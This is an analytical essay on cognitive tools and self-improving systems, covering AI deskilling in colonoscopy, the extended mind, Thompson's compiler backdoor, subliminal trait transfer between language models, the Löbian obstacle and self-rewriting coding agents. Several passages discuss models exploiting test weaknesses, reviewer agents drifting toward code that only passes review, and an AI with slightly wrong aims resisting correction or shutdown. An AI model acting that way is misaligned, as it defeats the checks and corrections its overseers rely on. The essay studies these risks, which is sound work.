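In a Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no loss of skill. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without detection software, then with it, and then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of examinations in the three periods. For inexperienced doctors, the rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, but after adjustment for differences between patients, the last was no better than the first.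 By Krakauer's test, the software was competitive in the milder sense, because it helped the beginners while they had it but left them no better afterwards.

The two studies may both be right. When researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, those doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may regain any lost skill once they stop using the software. The experienced Norwegian doctors also got no measurable help from it, so they may never have come to depend on it.

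The result for beginners does not rule out a small loss of skill from relying on the software. On average, their last period came about a year and a half after their first. One might expect a trainee to improve in that time, and a small gain from experience could have cancelled the loss. The trial had no comparison group of trainees who never used the software. Some of the beginners also did fewer than thirty examinations in the last period.

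Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed the wider medical evidence and concluded that it doesn't establish how large or lasting such losses of skill are. The strongest evidence is that people learn less when a tool does the part they were supposed to practise. The evidence that experts forget what they already know is much weaker. This difference perhaps fits Socrates' view of writing, which he recommended only for people who already knew their subject.

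### Engines weaken people too

Someone who drives everywhere gets out of breath on the stairs. Maudslay's apprentices took turns at a hand wheel partly to build up their arms, and an apprentice whose lathe ran on steam had to build his strength some other way. Krakauer's test even sorts physical tools the same way. A year of cycling to work leaves a person fitter even without the bicycle, while a year of driving does not.

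Physical tools can also deprive people of skills. The Birmingham workman who cut a seven-foot screw with a chisel and file had a skill that a machinist with a good lathe never needs to learn. And losing strength can do more harm than losing skill, because being unfit shortens people's lives and being bad at long division rarely does.

Shen and Tamkin mention a study of consultants without technical training who could do data science with AI but not after they lost access to it. The study called the AI an "exoskeleton", after the powered frames that help people lift heavy loads. The comparison is apt, because neither device necessarily makes its user stronger. Cognitive and physical tools therefore don't differ in whether they weaken the user, so this can't be the difference in kind that Adler's test requires. Any important difference must lie in what the weakness leads to.

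### Why a weak driver can still judge a car

A person doesn't need strong legs to judge or design a car. A man who can't walk a mile can still tell whether his car gets him to work and how long it takes, and Watt could have thought of the separate condenser from a sickbed. If everybody's muscles shrank, engines could keep improving.

Losing a skill is more of a problem when people need it to judge the work as well as to do it. A woman who has forgotten her French can't tell whether a program has translated her letter accurately. Similarly, programmers need debugging skills to write code and, as Shen and Tamkin point out, to notice when code written by AI is wrong. Their participants fell furthest behind in debugging.

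Inventors, too, often get their ideas from doing the work. Nasmyth thought of his machine for cutting nuts while struggling to make tiny ones with a file. If an assistant had quietly supplied slightly wrong nuts, he would have had less reason to invent anything and a poorer idea of what a better tool should do.

This asymmetry applies to fewer tasks than one might think. A diner who can't bake can still tell that a cake is dry. A driver who follows bad directions discovers the mistake on arriving in the wrong town. Someone who has forgotten long division can check an answer by multiplying. The problem arises when a person needs the lost skill to judge the work and nothing else reveals the error. A missed adenoma is a bad case because the patient may feel well for years.

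Tools for thinking and tools for strength can both leave people without the skill to judge the results. A cabinetmaker who has only ever cut joints by machine may not be able to see why one will fail. Cognitive tools cause this problem more often because more of the work they replace is judgment.

People who have lost strength usually find out the next time they lift something, but people who have lost a skill may not notice, which was Thamus's other charge against writing. In the Turkish experiment, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the students who had used AI overestimated how much they had learned. But people aren't always fooled. Among Shen and Tamkin's participants, those with AI rated their own learning lower than those without.

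Very few programmers can write the basic instructions that a chip carries out, but computing still works because a few can. It might also be enough for a few people to know how to debug code or examine a colon. But future experts have to start as beginners, who seem to lose the most by delegating. If experts stay in their jobs for thirty years, a company could stop training beginners and notice no problem for a decade, then find it had nobody to promote.

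Skill loss can also change whether an improvement loop grows. Suppose a new tool saves its makers ten hours, and the better tool they build with it saves another eleven. The gain is 1.1, so the loop grows. But if the makers are out of practice and lose two of those eleven hours to mistakes they would once have avoided, the second tool saves only nine. The gain is then 0.9, and the loop fades.

This brake works only while people do part of the inventing. In a loop that AI runs almost entirely by itself, people could forget everything they knew about programming without slowing it down, but they would no longer be able to tell whether it was still heading toward an outcome they wanted.

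### Otto's notebook

Some philosophers would say that all these experiments test the wrong thing. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined two people on their way to the Museum of Modern Art. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so the address in it is one of his beliefs. More generally, they argued that a process outside the head counts as thinking if it would count as thinking inside the head.

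In *How to Situate Cognition*, Wilson and Clark (2005) argue that when someone multiplies two three-digit numbers on paper, the calculation takes place partly in the brain and partly on the page. They consider the skull an arbitrary boundary for the process.

If Clark and Chalmers are right that a tool can be part of a person's mind, then taking away a student's chatbot before the exam is a bit like testing Inga, the woman in their example who relies on her own memory, after giving her a drug that blocks it. Her poor score would be real, but nobody would call it her true ability. On this view, ability means how well the person and the tool do together. Cole and Griffin similarly criticized psychologists who took people's tools away before measuring their minds.

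This reply has some force, but using a tool doesn't guarantee a good result even by the reply's own standard. The Turkish students did much better on practice problems with the chatbot than without it. But Shen and Tamkin's programmers were not significantly faster with AI, and the Polish doctors found adenomas no more often with their software than they previously had without it.

Adams and Aizawa (2001), in *The bounds of cognition*, deny that the notebook is part of Otto's mind. They agree that thinking could in principle happen outside the skull, just as some spiders digest prey outside their own bodies by injecting it with enzymes. But they argue that thinking doesn't extend into any tool people actually use.

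Part of Adams and Aizawa's reason is that written notes get their meaning from convention. The ink marks "53rd Street" refer to a street only because English speakers have agreed to use them that way, while Inga's memory refers to the street without any such agreement. Adams and Aizawa hold that a process must involve meaning that doesn't depend on convention to count as cognitive, and ink on paper has no such meaning.

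They also compare the notebook with a pair of lopping shears. A gardener with shears can cut branches that she couldn't break by hand, and we may treat the gardener and the shears as one system. But nobody thinks the processes in her muscles continue into the blades. In their view, a pencil helps a brain the same way shears help an arm.

For the toolmaker, it doesn't matter much who wins this argument. If the shears break, the thick branches stay on the tree, whether or not the shears were part of the gardener's arm. Likewise, if Otto leaves his notebook on the bus, he won't get to the museum. Calling the notebook part of his mind only means we describe him as having lost some of his beliefs instead of a useful object.

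Defenders of the extended mind can fairly reply that a notebook needn't be perfect, since memory fails too. Wilson and Clark themselves sort extensions of the mind partly by how durable and reliable they are. By that measure, many AI tools do worse than a notebook. Otto owns his notebook, and what he wrote in it will be the same tomorrow. A company can change a chatbot overnight, raise its price or shut it down. In the Polish centres, doctors were scheduled to work without their software on about half the days. A day like that is an inconvenience for someone who has kept the skill, but someone who never learned it can't do the job.

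Checking is an even harder problem for the reply. Suppose somebody crosses out 53rd Street in Otto's notebook and writes 35th. Otto and the notebook together now have a false belief, and he can't correct it by rereading the notebook. He needs another source that could disagree with it, such as a map, a friend or his own memory. A programmer who understands Trio can check her assistant's code against what she knows. One who had the assistant do everything can ask it whether the code is right, but she can't tell whether to believe the answer.

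## Whether people can check a tool that improves or replaces their judgment

When a crane drops its load, people nearby can see what happened because the crane doesn't affect their sight or judgment. A fault in a tool for judging is harder to find, since people may be using the tool itself to look for it. If a spelling checker's dictionary contains the misspelling "accomodate", a writer who relies on the checker will miss the mistake no matter how many times they run it.

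A writer who can still spell is better able to check a spellchecker than one who has lost the skill, but skill doesn't protect against every problem. Some faults pass from a tool to its successor without leaving anything people can inspect. Some successors will make so many decisions that nobody can verify them all in advance. Some tools change what their users want, so that a bad result looks good to the people who have to judge it.

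### A fault with no trace in the source code

Physical tools can pass on faults too. Any error in the lead screw of Maudslay's lathe reappeared in the screws the lathe cut, though a machinist could find the error by measuring one of them. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes an inherited software fault that nobody could find by reading the source code.

A compiler turns source code, which people can read, into machine code, which a computer runs. Programmers usually compile each new version of a compiler with the old version, so information can remain in the machine code after it has been removed from the source. Thompson's harmless example is a symbol for the vertical tab, a character whose code number is 11. A programmer first writes the number 11 into the compiler's source and compiles it. The programmer can then replace the 11 in the source with the symbol itself,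 because the compiled version already contains the number and will copy it into every later version.

Thompson showed that a malicious change can survive in the same way. His altered compiler added a secret password whenever it compiled the login program. Whenever it compiled a compiler, it altered the new one to do both of these things. He could then delete every sign of the alterations from the source code, so people reading it would find nothing wrong, but recompiling it with the altered compiler would put them back. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) reports that Thompson tried this on another group at Bell Labs, who never noticed.

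Wheeler's remedy, which he traces to a 1998 post by Henry Spencer, is to check a compiler using a second compiler with a different origin.

1. Compile A's source code with the unrelated compiler. The result, B, should do whatever the source describes, though its machine code will look different from A's.
2. Use B to compile A's source code again, which produces C.
3. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

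If A is a faithful translation of its source, A and B do the same job, so they must produce the same output from the same input. A produces a copy of itself from that source, so B's output, C, should also be a copy of A. If A contains a hidden fault that isn't in the source, C will lack it and differ from A. The second compiler can be slow or even faulty, as long as its faults don't affect this compilation.

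Wheeler recommends first having A compile its own source, to confirm that it can reproduce itself. A compiler with Thompson's fault passes that test, because comparing a tool with a copy it made of itself can't reveal an error they share. Similarly, a domed plate fits a hollow one, and the workman finds the error only when he tries a third plate.

A match in the third step shows only that the source code accurately describes the compiler, so somebody still has to read the source. The check also fails if the second compiler contains the same hidden fault. Wheeler thought a patient attacker could alter several compilers, but a tester can repeat the check with more compilers, and the attacker would need to have altered every one to avoid detection.

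### Cats in a list of numbers

AI companies often train models on text that other models have generated. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that this can pass on a trait unrelated to the text, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers tell one copy of a model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers. Then they train another copy, the student, on the remaining lists and ask it to name its favourite animal. In many cases the student has become much more likely to name cats.

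*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) reports that the effect also appeared when the teacher produced computer code or written reasoning instead of numbers. It didn't appear when the teacher and student came from different base models. A love of cats is harmless, but a model can pass on worse traits in the same way. A politically biased model might write mathematics exercises for its successor, and the successor could acquire the bias even though the exercises never mention politics.

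Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which makes it favour cats and also happens to change which numbers it produces. A student with the same internal structure can match those numbers by acquiring the same shift, and so it also acquires the preference for cats. Almost none of the preference passed to the student when the researchers cancelled the shift but kept the instruction, but it did pass when they added the shift without any instruction.

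Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that an unrelated model isn't entirely safe, although this explanation suggests it should be. They trained many small models on a biased teacher's numbers and compared them with others trained on ordinary numbers. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of the students favoured the animal more than any of the comparison students did, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and saw their original training data in a different order, the share fell to 19% and the typical gain to less than one point. The largest gain in that group was still 61 points.

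The effect depends a lot on how researchers train and question the student. Nief and colleagues found that a student trained to like wolves named them in 50% of answers when the conversation opened with the same standard instruction as in training, but in only 13% when it opened with none. The original model named them in 9%. They saw no effect in the Llama 3.1 models, and none when they retrained all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on. Tang and colleagues did see the effect when they retrained all the weights, so full retraining isn't a reliable defence.

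Scrambling the data may not be reliable either. In earlier experiments cited in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), shuffling the numbers or rewording the text destroyed the signal. But Tang and colleagues built random lists that matched the teacher's only in how often each number appeared. These lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect in one family of models and 5% to 36% in another.

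These experiments mostly concern animals, and Tang and colleagues worked mainly with small models. Xie and Hu also point out that the research covers a single round of training, so we don't know whether a trait would last through many generations. The experiments also don't show that a model can inherit a blind spot, such as one for a certain type of bug. Still, they make it unwise to treat two closely related models as independent reviewers. If one checks the other's work and finds nothing, they may share a flaw that neither detects, somewhat as a compiler can successfully reproduce itself and still be flawed.

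### Finding a trait without knowing what it is

Defences against subliminal learning used to require researchers to know which trait to look for. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, remove that requirement by having one teacher model produce data for several unrelated tasks. They train a fresh copy of the same model on each dataset and look for a change that is nearly the same in every copy. Because each task teaches a different skill, the shared change should reflect the teacher's trait, which is passed on through all the datasets.

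For example, three sets of data might push the model towards owls by 1.9, 2 and 2.1 units, and towards better programming by 1, 4 and 10. The average push is larger for programming, at 5 units against 2. But the method divides each average by its variance, which measures how much the figures differ. The variance is 14 for programming and less than 0.01 for owls, so owls score far higher. Researchers can then exaggerate the suspicious change to see its effect. In the experiments, this made the models begin to mention the animal in answers about other subjects. Removing the change suppressed the preference and hardly affected the model's performance on the tasks.

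The method always picks out some change, harmful or not, so a person has to interpret the change. It can also miss a trait that helps with the tasks, because the trait then varies along with the skill. Egan and colleagues think this is unlikely for the traits at issue. That seems right for a love of owls, but less so for a habit of exploiting weaknesses in tests, which would raise scores most where the tests were weakest. An improvement loop that selects for high scores would favour such a habit.

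A line of models can also develop a fault that the first one didn't have. If each model learns mainly from the previous model's output, common patterns become more common and rare ones disappear, which researchers call model collapse. Similarly, if a locksmith cuts each key from the last copy, every key closely resembles the one before, but the twentieth may not open the door. The locksmith can prevent this by copying the original key, and Xie and Hu describe a similar remedy for models, which is to keep human-made data in every generation's training data.

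### Trusting a reasoner as good as oneself

A maker might try to prove in advance that the successor will reason correctly, instead of searching for faults afterwards. This approach is limited even when the successor reasons exactly as its maker does.

Imagine a machine that inspects new bridges and opens one only if it can prove, from a fixed set of axioms, that the bridge will hold. It is about to build a second machine, with the same axioms and rule, to inspect bridges in another country. To be sure that the second machine will open only safe bridges, the first has to prove that, for every bridge, if the axioms prove it will hold, then it will hold.

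This looks too obvious to need a proof, but the machine can't prove it. To see why, replace "the bridge will hold" with "0 = 1". The axioms prove that 0 = 1 is false. If they also proved "if the axioms prove 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it would follow that they never prove 0 = 1. The axioms would then have proved their own consistency, and the logician Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent set of axioms that includes ordinary arithmetic can do that. (The bridge inspector needs arithmetic.)

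Löb's theorem extends the result to every statement. A consistent system can prove "if A is provable, then A is true" only when it can prove A itself. So the first machine can confirm the second machine's verdict that a bridge will hold only if it can prove this for itself, which largely removes the reason for building a second machine. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty, now known as the Löbian obstacle, in 2013.

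*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that the first machine can request the second one's proof and check it line by line. This works for any single bridge, but the first machine has to wait for each proof and check every one. The paper also points out that the machine can't establish a general trust in its own reasoning. A faster successor with the same axioms is no harder to trust, so the obstacle isn't really the successor's cleverness.

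One way around this problem is to give the successor weaker axioms, because a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is sound. But then each generation can prove less than the one before, which fits poorly with the aim of improvement. Limiting the successor to short proofs doesn't obviously help, since *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.

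Other proposals change the rules of reasoning. The 2013 work on rational agency suggests different conditions for when an agent may act. Löb's theorem applies only to logics that meet certain conditions, and *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) looks for useful logics that don't meet them. The agent then has to give up some principle it might have wanted to use when reasoning about itself.

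Dropping the demand for proof may be more promising, because Löb's theorem doesn't apply to reasoning with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines trust without mentioning proof. One agent trusts another if it wouldn't modify the other given the chance. The paper shows that an agent that picks its whole plan of action at once never does better by modifying itself, provided that its rewards depend on what it does and not on how it thinks, because the plan could already have included anything the modification would achieve.

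Demski and colleagues don't find this very satisfying, because an agent that has already decided everything has no later decision-maker to trust. For an agent that decides one step at a time, they first have to assume that its separate decisions won't work against each other. They call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" and try to replace it with better ones, but they present all their results as sketches.

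The obstacle rules out a certain kind of guarantee, but not reasonable confidence. A surgeon who goes on holiday leaves her patients with a colleague because he has a good record, without proving that he will always be right. The makers of a new tool can similarly rely on its results in tests, if they can find a way to test it.

### Version 2 has to build version 3

Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was an improvement. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) calls this requirement impractical and replaces it with tests. A coding agent edits its own code to produce a new agent, which tries a set of programming problems. The system keeps the promising agents and lets them produce more. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that this process raised the share of problems solved from 20% to 50%.

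The tests measure the right thing only if systems that program well are also good at improving themselves. That is plausible for a coding agent, because rewriting its own code is a programming task. But people want version 2 partly for its ability to build version 3, and version 3 partly for its ability to build version 4. A full test of version 2 would require the whole series, which doesn't exist when people have to decide whether to keep version 2.

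Wang, Piękos and colleagues, in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that how well agents score on programming problems doesn't match how good they are at producing better agents. They therefore judge an agent partly by its descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that the Huxley-Gödel Machine combines the results of all an agent's descendants so far. This is a better measure, but it can only count descendants that have already been built.

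The mismatch could be worse outside programming, since a program that gets better at marking essays doesn't get better at rewriting itself as a result. *Hyperagents* (2026) responds by letting the system rewrite its own rewriting procedure. This gives the system a way to improve the procedure, but testers then have to test the procedure too.

This regress matters more as the gain rises, because the loop's makers learn less from testing the early versions. With a gain of 0.5, the first two improvements account for three-quarters of the total the loop will ever produce, so testing two generations would cover most of it. With a gain of 1.1, they account for less than 0.2% of the total after fifty rounds.

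Testers can at least prevent a system from fitting itself to the test. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* mentions one system that keeps a rewrite only after an evaluation the system can't see. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes another, in which a reviewing agent changes along with the coding agent it reviews. A reviewer that improves may catch subtler mistakes, but the two agents could also drift together towards code that merely passes review. The system still runs a full set of programming problems, a standard that neither agent can alter.

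### Gandhi's pill

Writers on self-improving AI often use the example of a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he doesn't want anyone to die and can foresee what he would do after taking it. If someone secretly gave it to him, he would afterwards be glad to have taken it. His approval would be evidence that the pill had worked, but not that taking it was a good idea.

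The opinions of some people whose judgment has changed are worth considering. A woman who learns to read at forty will probably be glad she did, and her opinion of reading is worth more than the one she had at thirty-nine, when she didn't know what it was like.

Asking how likely the person would be to approve of a bad change helps tell these cases apart. Suppose a mental enhancement has an even chance of being good. If it makes 99% of people approve of it whether it is good or bad, their approval leaves the chance at 50%. A subtler enhancement might lead 95% of people to approve if it is good and 70% if it is bad. One person's approval then raises the chance that it is good to only 58%, but one person's regret lowers it to 14%. Regret is stronger evidence because the enhancement makes approval likely whether it is good or bad.

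People can better assess a change to their judgment if they can reverse it. A man who has drunk three glasses of wine may be sure he is driving well, but his opinion the next morning is more useful, because he remembers the evening and has his usual judgment back. A trial period for an enhancement could work the same way, provided the effects wear off and the person agrees to stop.

People who never took the enhancement can also judge it if they can follow the enhanced person's reasons. An enhanced engineer who rejects a bridge design can point to the beam that will fail. But if she says she now sees why a few deaths don't matter, her colleagues can't tell whether the enhancement has improved her moral judgment or damaged it. Her record with beams doesn't settle the question, because it only shows that she is good at engineering.

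Gradual changes are harder to catch. A hundred weak pills might each make Gandhi slightly more tolerant of violence, and at every stage he might find the next one acceptable. As with the locksmith's keys, it is safer to compare each version with the original than with the one before. But this method also treats real moral progress as an error. Someone who grew up thinking slavery was acceptable should not have to keep her childhood opinions as the standard.

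Gandhi doesn't trust the man he would become, as Demski and colleagues define trust, because he would prevent the change if he could. This distrust keeps bad aims stable as well as good ones. Like Gandhi, a murderer might refuse a pill that would change his aims, even if it would make him peaceful, and an AI system with slightly wrong aims could resist correction. Demski and colleagues therefore also want AI systems to trust people, meaning that the systems have no wish to interfere when somebody tries to modify them or shut them down.

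Physical tools can also change the standards people judge them by, as Bergson expected of the steam engine. But that change was slow enough that many people still remembered life without the engine and could object. If millions of people start using a cognitive tool in the same year, few people might be left who could do that.

### When checking is easy

People constantly check work that they couldn't have done themselves. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 may take a couple of dozen divisions. If somebody suggests 89 and 97, a single multiplication shows that the answer is right, however clever or dishonest that person is. Checking is a strong reply to the worry about cleverer tools when a quick test covers everything people want. It is a much weaker reply for a plan to redesign a city, because the test takes thirty years and people disagree about what counts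 as passing.

Formal proofs make some very difficult work easy to check. Each line has to follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a simple program can check a proof that only a brilliant mathematician could have found. The bridge inspector could safely accept a proof for each bridge from a machine far cleverer than itself. The checking program might have a fault, but it can be small enough for people to read, and different people can write separate versions and compare the results.

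A proof can't show that people chose the right statement to prove. Suppose a company wants a program that sorts a list of names, and asks for a proof that the output is always in alphabetical order. A program that deletes all the names would pass, because an empty list is never out of order. The company should also have required the output to contain the same names as the input. That mistake is easy to spot, but few people could write down everything they want from an economic policy or a new AI model. A proof about a real bridge also depends on the steel being as strong as the axioms assume.

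A third reason for optimism is that people with better judgment also find more faults. If an engineer makes 100 mistakes and her reviewer catches 80, 20 remain. If better tools halve her mistakes and help the reviewer catch 90% of them, only 5 remain. Better tools can therefore make checking more reliable, as long as they don't also create new faults that neither the engineer nor the reviewer can see.

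A second reviewer helps only if it misses different things from the first. If one reviewer misses 10% of faults, adding an exact copy still leaves 10%. Adding a reviewer that misses 30% leaves 3%, provided the two make their mistakes independently. A company with one excellent AI reviewer may therefore gain more from a mediocre one with a different origin than from a second copy of the first.

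## Greater ability without better aims

A tool can pass every check its makers run and still do terrible damage, because it works just as well for someone with terrible aims. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, the philosophers Persson and Savulescu defend their 2008 argument that making people cleverer without making them morally better could be dangerous. They were thinking mainly of biomedical enhancement, but the argument is much the same whether the extra ability comes from a pill or a computer. Slightly rearranged, it goes like this.

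1. It is easier to harm people than to help them to the same extent.
2. As knowledge grows, more people gain the means to do great harm.
3. In a large population, a few people will want to use those means.
4. Cognitive enhancement speeds up the growth of knowledge.
5. So, unless people also become morally better, cognitive enhancement makes a catastrophe more likely.

Steps 2 and 3 don't require anybody to become worse. Suppose each person with the means to destroy a city has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year. The chance that somebody destroys a city that year is 0.1% if a thousand people have the means, and 63% if a million do. Persson and Savulescu expect that perhaps millions of people will be able to destroy life on Earth this century, and they doubt that human morality will adjust by itself. They think morality evolved in small groups with simple technology, where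 nobody could hurt people far away or in the distant future.

They say only that scientific progress is worse "in one respect", and they don't recommend stopping it. In later work they speculated that technological progress has been bad on the whole since about the middle of the twentieth century, when it first produced the means to end life on Earth, and that it will stay bad until people can handle those means responsibly.

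### Is it easier to harm than to help?

The bioethicist Harris (2010) called step 1 "manifestly absurd" in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*. Persson and Savulescu reply with the example of a car. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by ploughing into a crowd, but few will ever get the chance to save as many, because that requires people who are already in danger and within reach. Donors to good charities seem to be an exception, since by one estimate each could save 1,350 lives, but they can do so only because the world is very unequal and other people have already built the charities. Persson and Savulescu argue that a fair comparison would be with agencies that killed people just as cheaply.

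Smallpox is a better test, because people have both spread it and fought it on a large scale. It killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, and the World Health Organization needed ten years and the cooperation of every country to eradicate it. Someone who released the virus in major airports could start a global epidemic much faster. Spreading smallpox also takes less knowledge than protecting people from it, which required a vaccine. English colonists spread it with infected blankets.

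Doing harm was therefore quicker and easier than helping, but this comparison leaves out how long the help lasts. Those 300 million smallpox deaths average three million a year. If the disease would otherwise have kept killing at that rate, eradication has saved nearly 150 million lives since 1977, and the number is still rising.

Persson and Savulescu also compare a life to a house of cards, which falls if anyone removes a single card. A killer needs to remove only one of the conditions that keep a person alive, whereas a rescuer secures only one of them. They conclude that the rescuer can't take credit for all the years that follow, so saving a life does less good than taking it does harm. This conflicts with their own definition of benefiting someone, which is making her better off than she would otherwise have been. If a man pulls a drowning girl out of a river and she lives for seventy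 more years, he has benefited her by seventy years, as many as he would have taken by drowning her.

Step 1 is clearly true of one act, ending all life on Earth. Harris pointed out that someone could save the world just as quickly by killing the person about to destroy it. But another person might try the next day, and if anyone succeeds, nobody can undo it. For less extreme harms, step 1 holds only in a weaker form, which is all the rest of the argument needs. A single person can often do damage at will, while helping on the same scale tends to take luck or years of work.

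### Knowing better and doing better

Harris thought the reliable ways to improve people morally were upbringing, education and general improvements in thinking. On this view step 5 is wrong, because people who reason better should also become morally better. His example is racism, which rests partly on false beliefs that education can correct.

Persson and Savulescu agree that education helps against racism but think it isn't enough. As Harris himself admitted, people often know what is right and fail to do it, like a man who keeps meaning to phone his lonely mother, and a better argument isn't what they need. Persson and Savulescu suspect that many people's opposition to racism hides a hostility that returns when resources run short, and they cite the violence of the 1990s in Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia. They therefore want researchers to look for biomedical ways to strengthen altruism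 and the sense of justice.

Persson and Savulescu cite an estimate that supports Harris's position. Steven Pinker calculated that the wars of the twentieth century would have killed two billion people, instead of 100 million, if they had killed the same proportion of the population as wars in a typical tribal society. That twentyfold difference came about without drugs. Persson and Savulescu answer that weapons have become so powerful that one more outbreak of violence could be catastrophic. They may be right, but then even a large moral improvement might not be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

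Harris also worried about freedom, which he located in the gap between knowing the good and doing it. *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* replies that if people can be free even though causes fully determine their choices, a treatment that leads them to do what they think is good more often doesn't make them less free. It adds that if freedom requires choices that nothing fully determines, no treatment can work completely. This argument is persuasive when people choose the treatment, but it doesn't settle whether a government could impose it.

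In the example of the million people who could each destroy a city, halving everyone's willingness to do it would lower the yearly chance that someone destroys a city from 63% to 39%. A defence that stopped 99 out of 100 attempts would lower it to about 1%. Moral improvement would have to make people a hundred times less willing to achieve the same result. The people who most need it are also probably the least likely to volunteer for a drug or an ethics class.

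### What a cognitive tool adds to a rifle

Physical tools also let people do more harm. A man with a rifle can kill from further away than a man with a knife, and a runaway lorry does more damage than a runaway handcart. But a rifle mostly increases a harm that people already understand, and they know roughly how to protect themselves, for example by taking cover.

A cognitive tool can help people find harms and defences that nobody had thought of. A program that predicts how chemicals affect the body could help someone find a new poison or its antidote. Mythos Preview helped to find ten thousand software flaws. Attackers might have used any of them to break into someone's computer, but the computer's owner could now repair them.

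These effects don't simply cancel out, because an attacker needs only one method that works. Suppose there are ten ways to attack a city's water supply, and each defence works 95% of the time. If someone tries all ten, the chance that every defence holds is about 60%. If a program finds forty more ways, and the city builds equally good defences against them, the chance that all fifty hold falls to about 8%. To get it back to 60%, each defence would need to work 99% of the time.

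A single defence can also stop many attacks. A good air filter catches viruses that nobody has identified, so a program that helped engineers design cheap filters might protect a building against more attacks than another program could invent. Better thinking can therefore favour attackers or defenders, depending on what people use it to look for.

General-purpose physical tools blur this contrast, since a lathe can make parts for a rifle or a water pump. But somebody has to think of the rifle before a lathe can make its parts.

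### Law and custom at human speed

Suppose a legislature takes five years to notice a danger, agree on a law and enforce it. A dangerous tool that doubles in power every two years will be nearly six times as powerful by then. One that doubles every six months will be about a thousand times as powerful, and the law may apply to something nobody uses any more.

Engelbart complained in 2002 about a law that had fallen behind in this way. The United States was tightening its control over copying even though digital copies cost nothing to make. He rejected the idea that people should wait patiently for better laws. He blamed legislators who barely understood the issue and the political power of companies with an interest in the old ways of using information. A faster legislature with those problems would have passed bad laws sooner.

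Some rules don't need to change as technology does. A law against murder already covers weapons nobody has invented yet. The trouble is greatest where a rule depends on the details of a technology, or where punishment comes too late to help, as it would after a deliberate pandemic.

Officials could also use cognitive tools to spend less time reading evidence and drafting rules, but some steps can't be shortened. Observing a drug's ten-year effects takes ten years, and voters may need to live with a new technology for a while before they form an opinion of it. Customs take even longer, because they depend on people seeing how things turn out for others.

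The seriousness of this risk depends on how fast the loop runs. Hanson understood Yudkowsky to be predicting an AI system that could go from much stupider than people to much smarter in less than a week. He found this hard to believe because growth had never been remotely that fast, and he noted that the key issues came from the change happening so much faster than people could react. He wondered whether the makers could slow the system down as it approached human ability, to see what its goals were. He also suggested that emulations, which are computer simulations of particular human brains, might be fast enough to keep track of it. A legislature would presumably need some way to slow the loop and some way to speed up the people who watch it.

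### When an early lead grows

A fast loop could also give enormous power to whoever starts first, even with a lead of only a day. Yudkowsky imagined a country that learned to run researchers on computer chips one day before its rivals. If it also had advanced nanotechnology, within an hour the researchers might be thinking 100,000 times faster than people. At that speed, they would do more than eleven years' work in the next hour.

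Hanson replied in a 2008 post called "Total Tech Wars". He wrote that anyone can describe a new technology as a war, because every new technology makes some people richer than others. This description is dangerous because it can be self-fulfilling. If a country believes its rivals want total victory, it stops sharing what it knows and puts everything into winning, which gives its rivals good reason to do the same. Hanson pointed out that most competition happens within a system of peace and property, where the winners rarely hurt anybody much by spending their gains. He added that governments had already wasted a lot of money on technological races they were sure they had to win.

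Yudkowsky objected that some technologies let one winner take everything, whatever people believe about them. He distinguished three cases. In the first, progress is smooth enough that nobody can dominate, even if everyone keeps secrets. In the second, it is somewhat steep, so a leader who keeps secrets pulls away but one who shares does not. In the third, progress contains cliffs, where one more discovery lets its owner take over, no matter how much everyone shared beforehand. Beliefs about war can be self-fulfilling only in the second case. He thought nanotechnology probably belonged in the second case and AI in the third. Hanson said Yudkowsky would need "a damn good additional argument" to claim so much for one technology, and that he hadn't heard it yet.

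In the research equation, dA/dt = c · A^p, the returns, p, determine whether a lead shrinks or grows. For example, one company might start with tools 21% better than its rival's, with each doing all its research with its own tools and learning nothing from the other. If c is 0.1 a year, as before, the lead shrinks to 11% after 18 years when p is 0.5 and stays at 21% when p is 1. When p is 1.5, the leader's tools are by then 121 times as good as its rival's. So Hanson and Yudkowsky could each be right about different technologies.

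Copying keeps a lead small only if it is quick compared with how fast the tools improve. Suppose rivals copy the leader's tools after six months. If the tools double in quality every two years, the leader's are never more than 19% better than its rivals', but if they double every month, the leader's can be 64 times as good.

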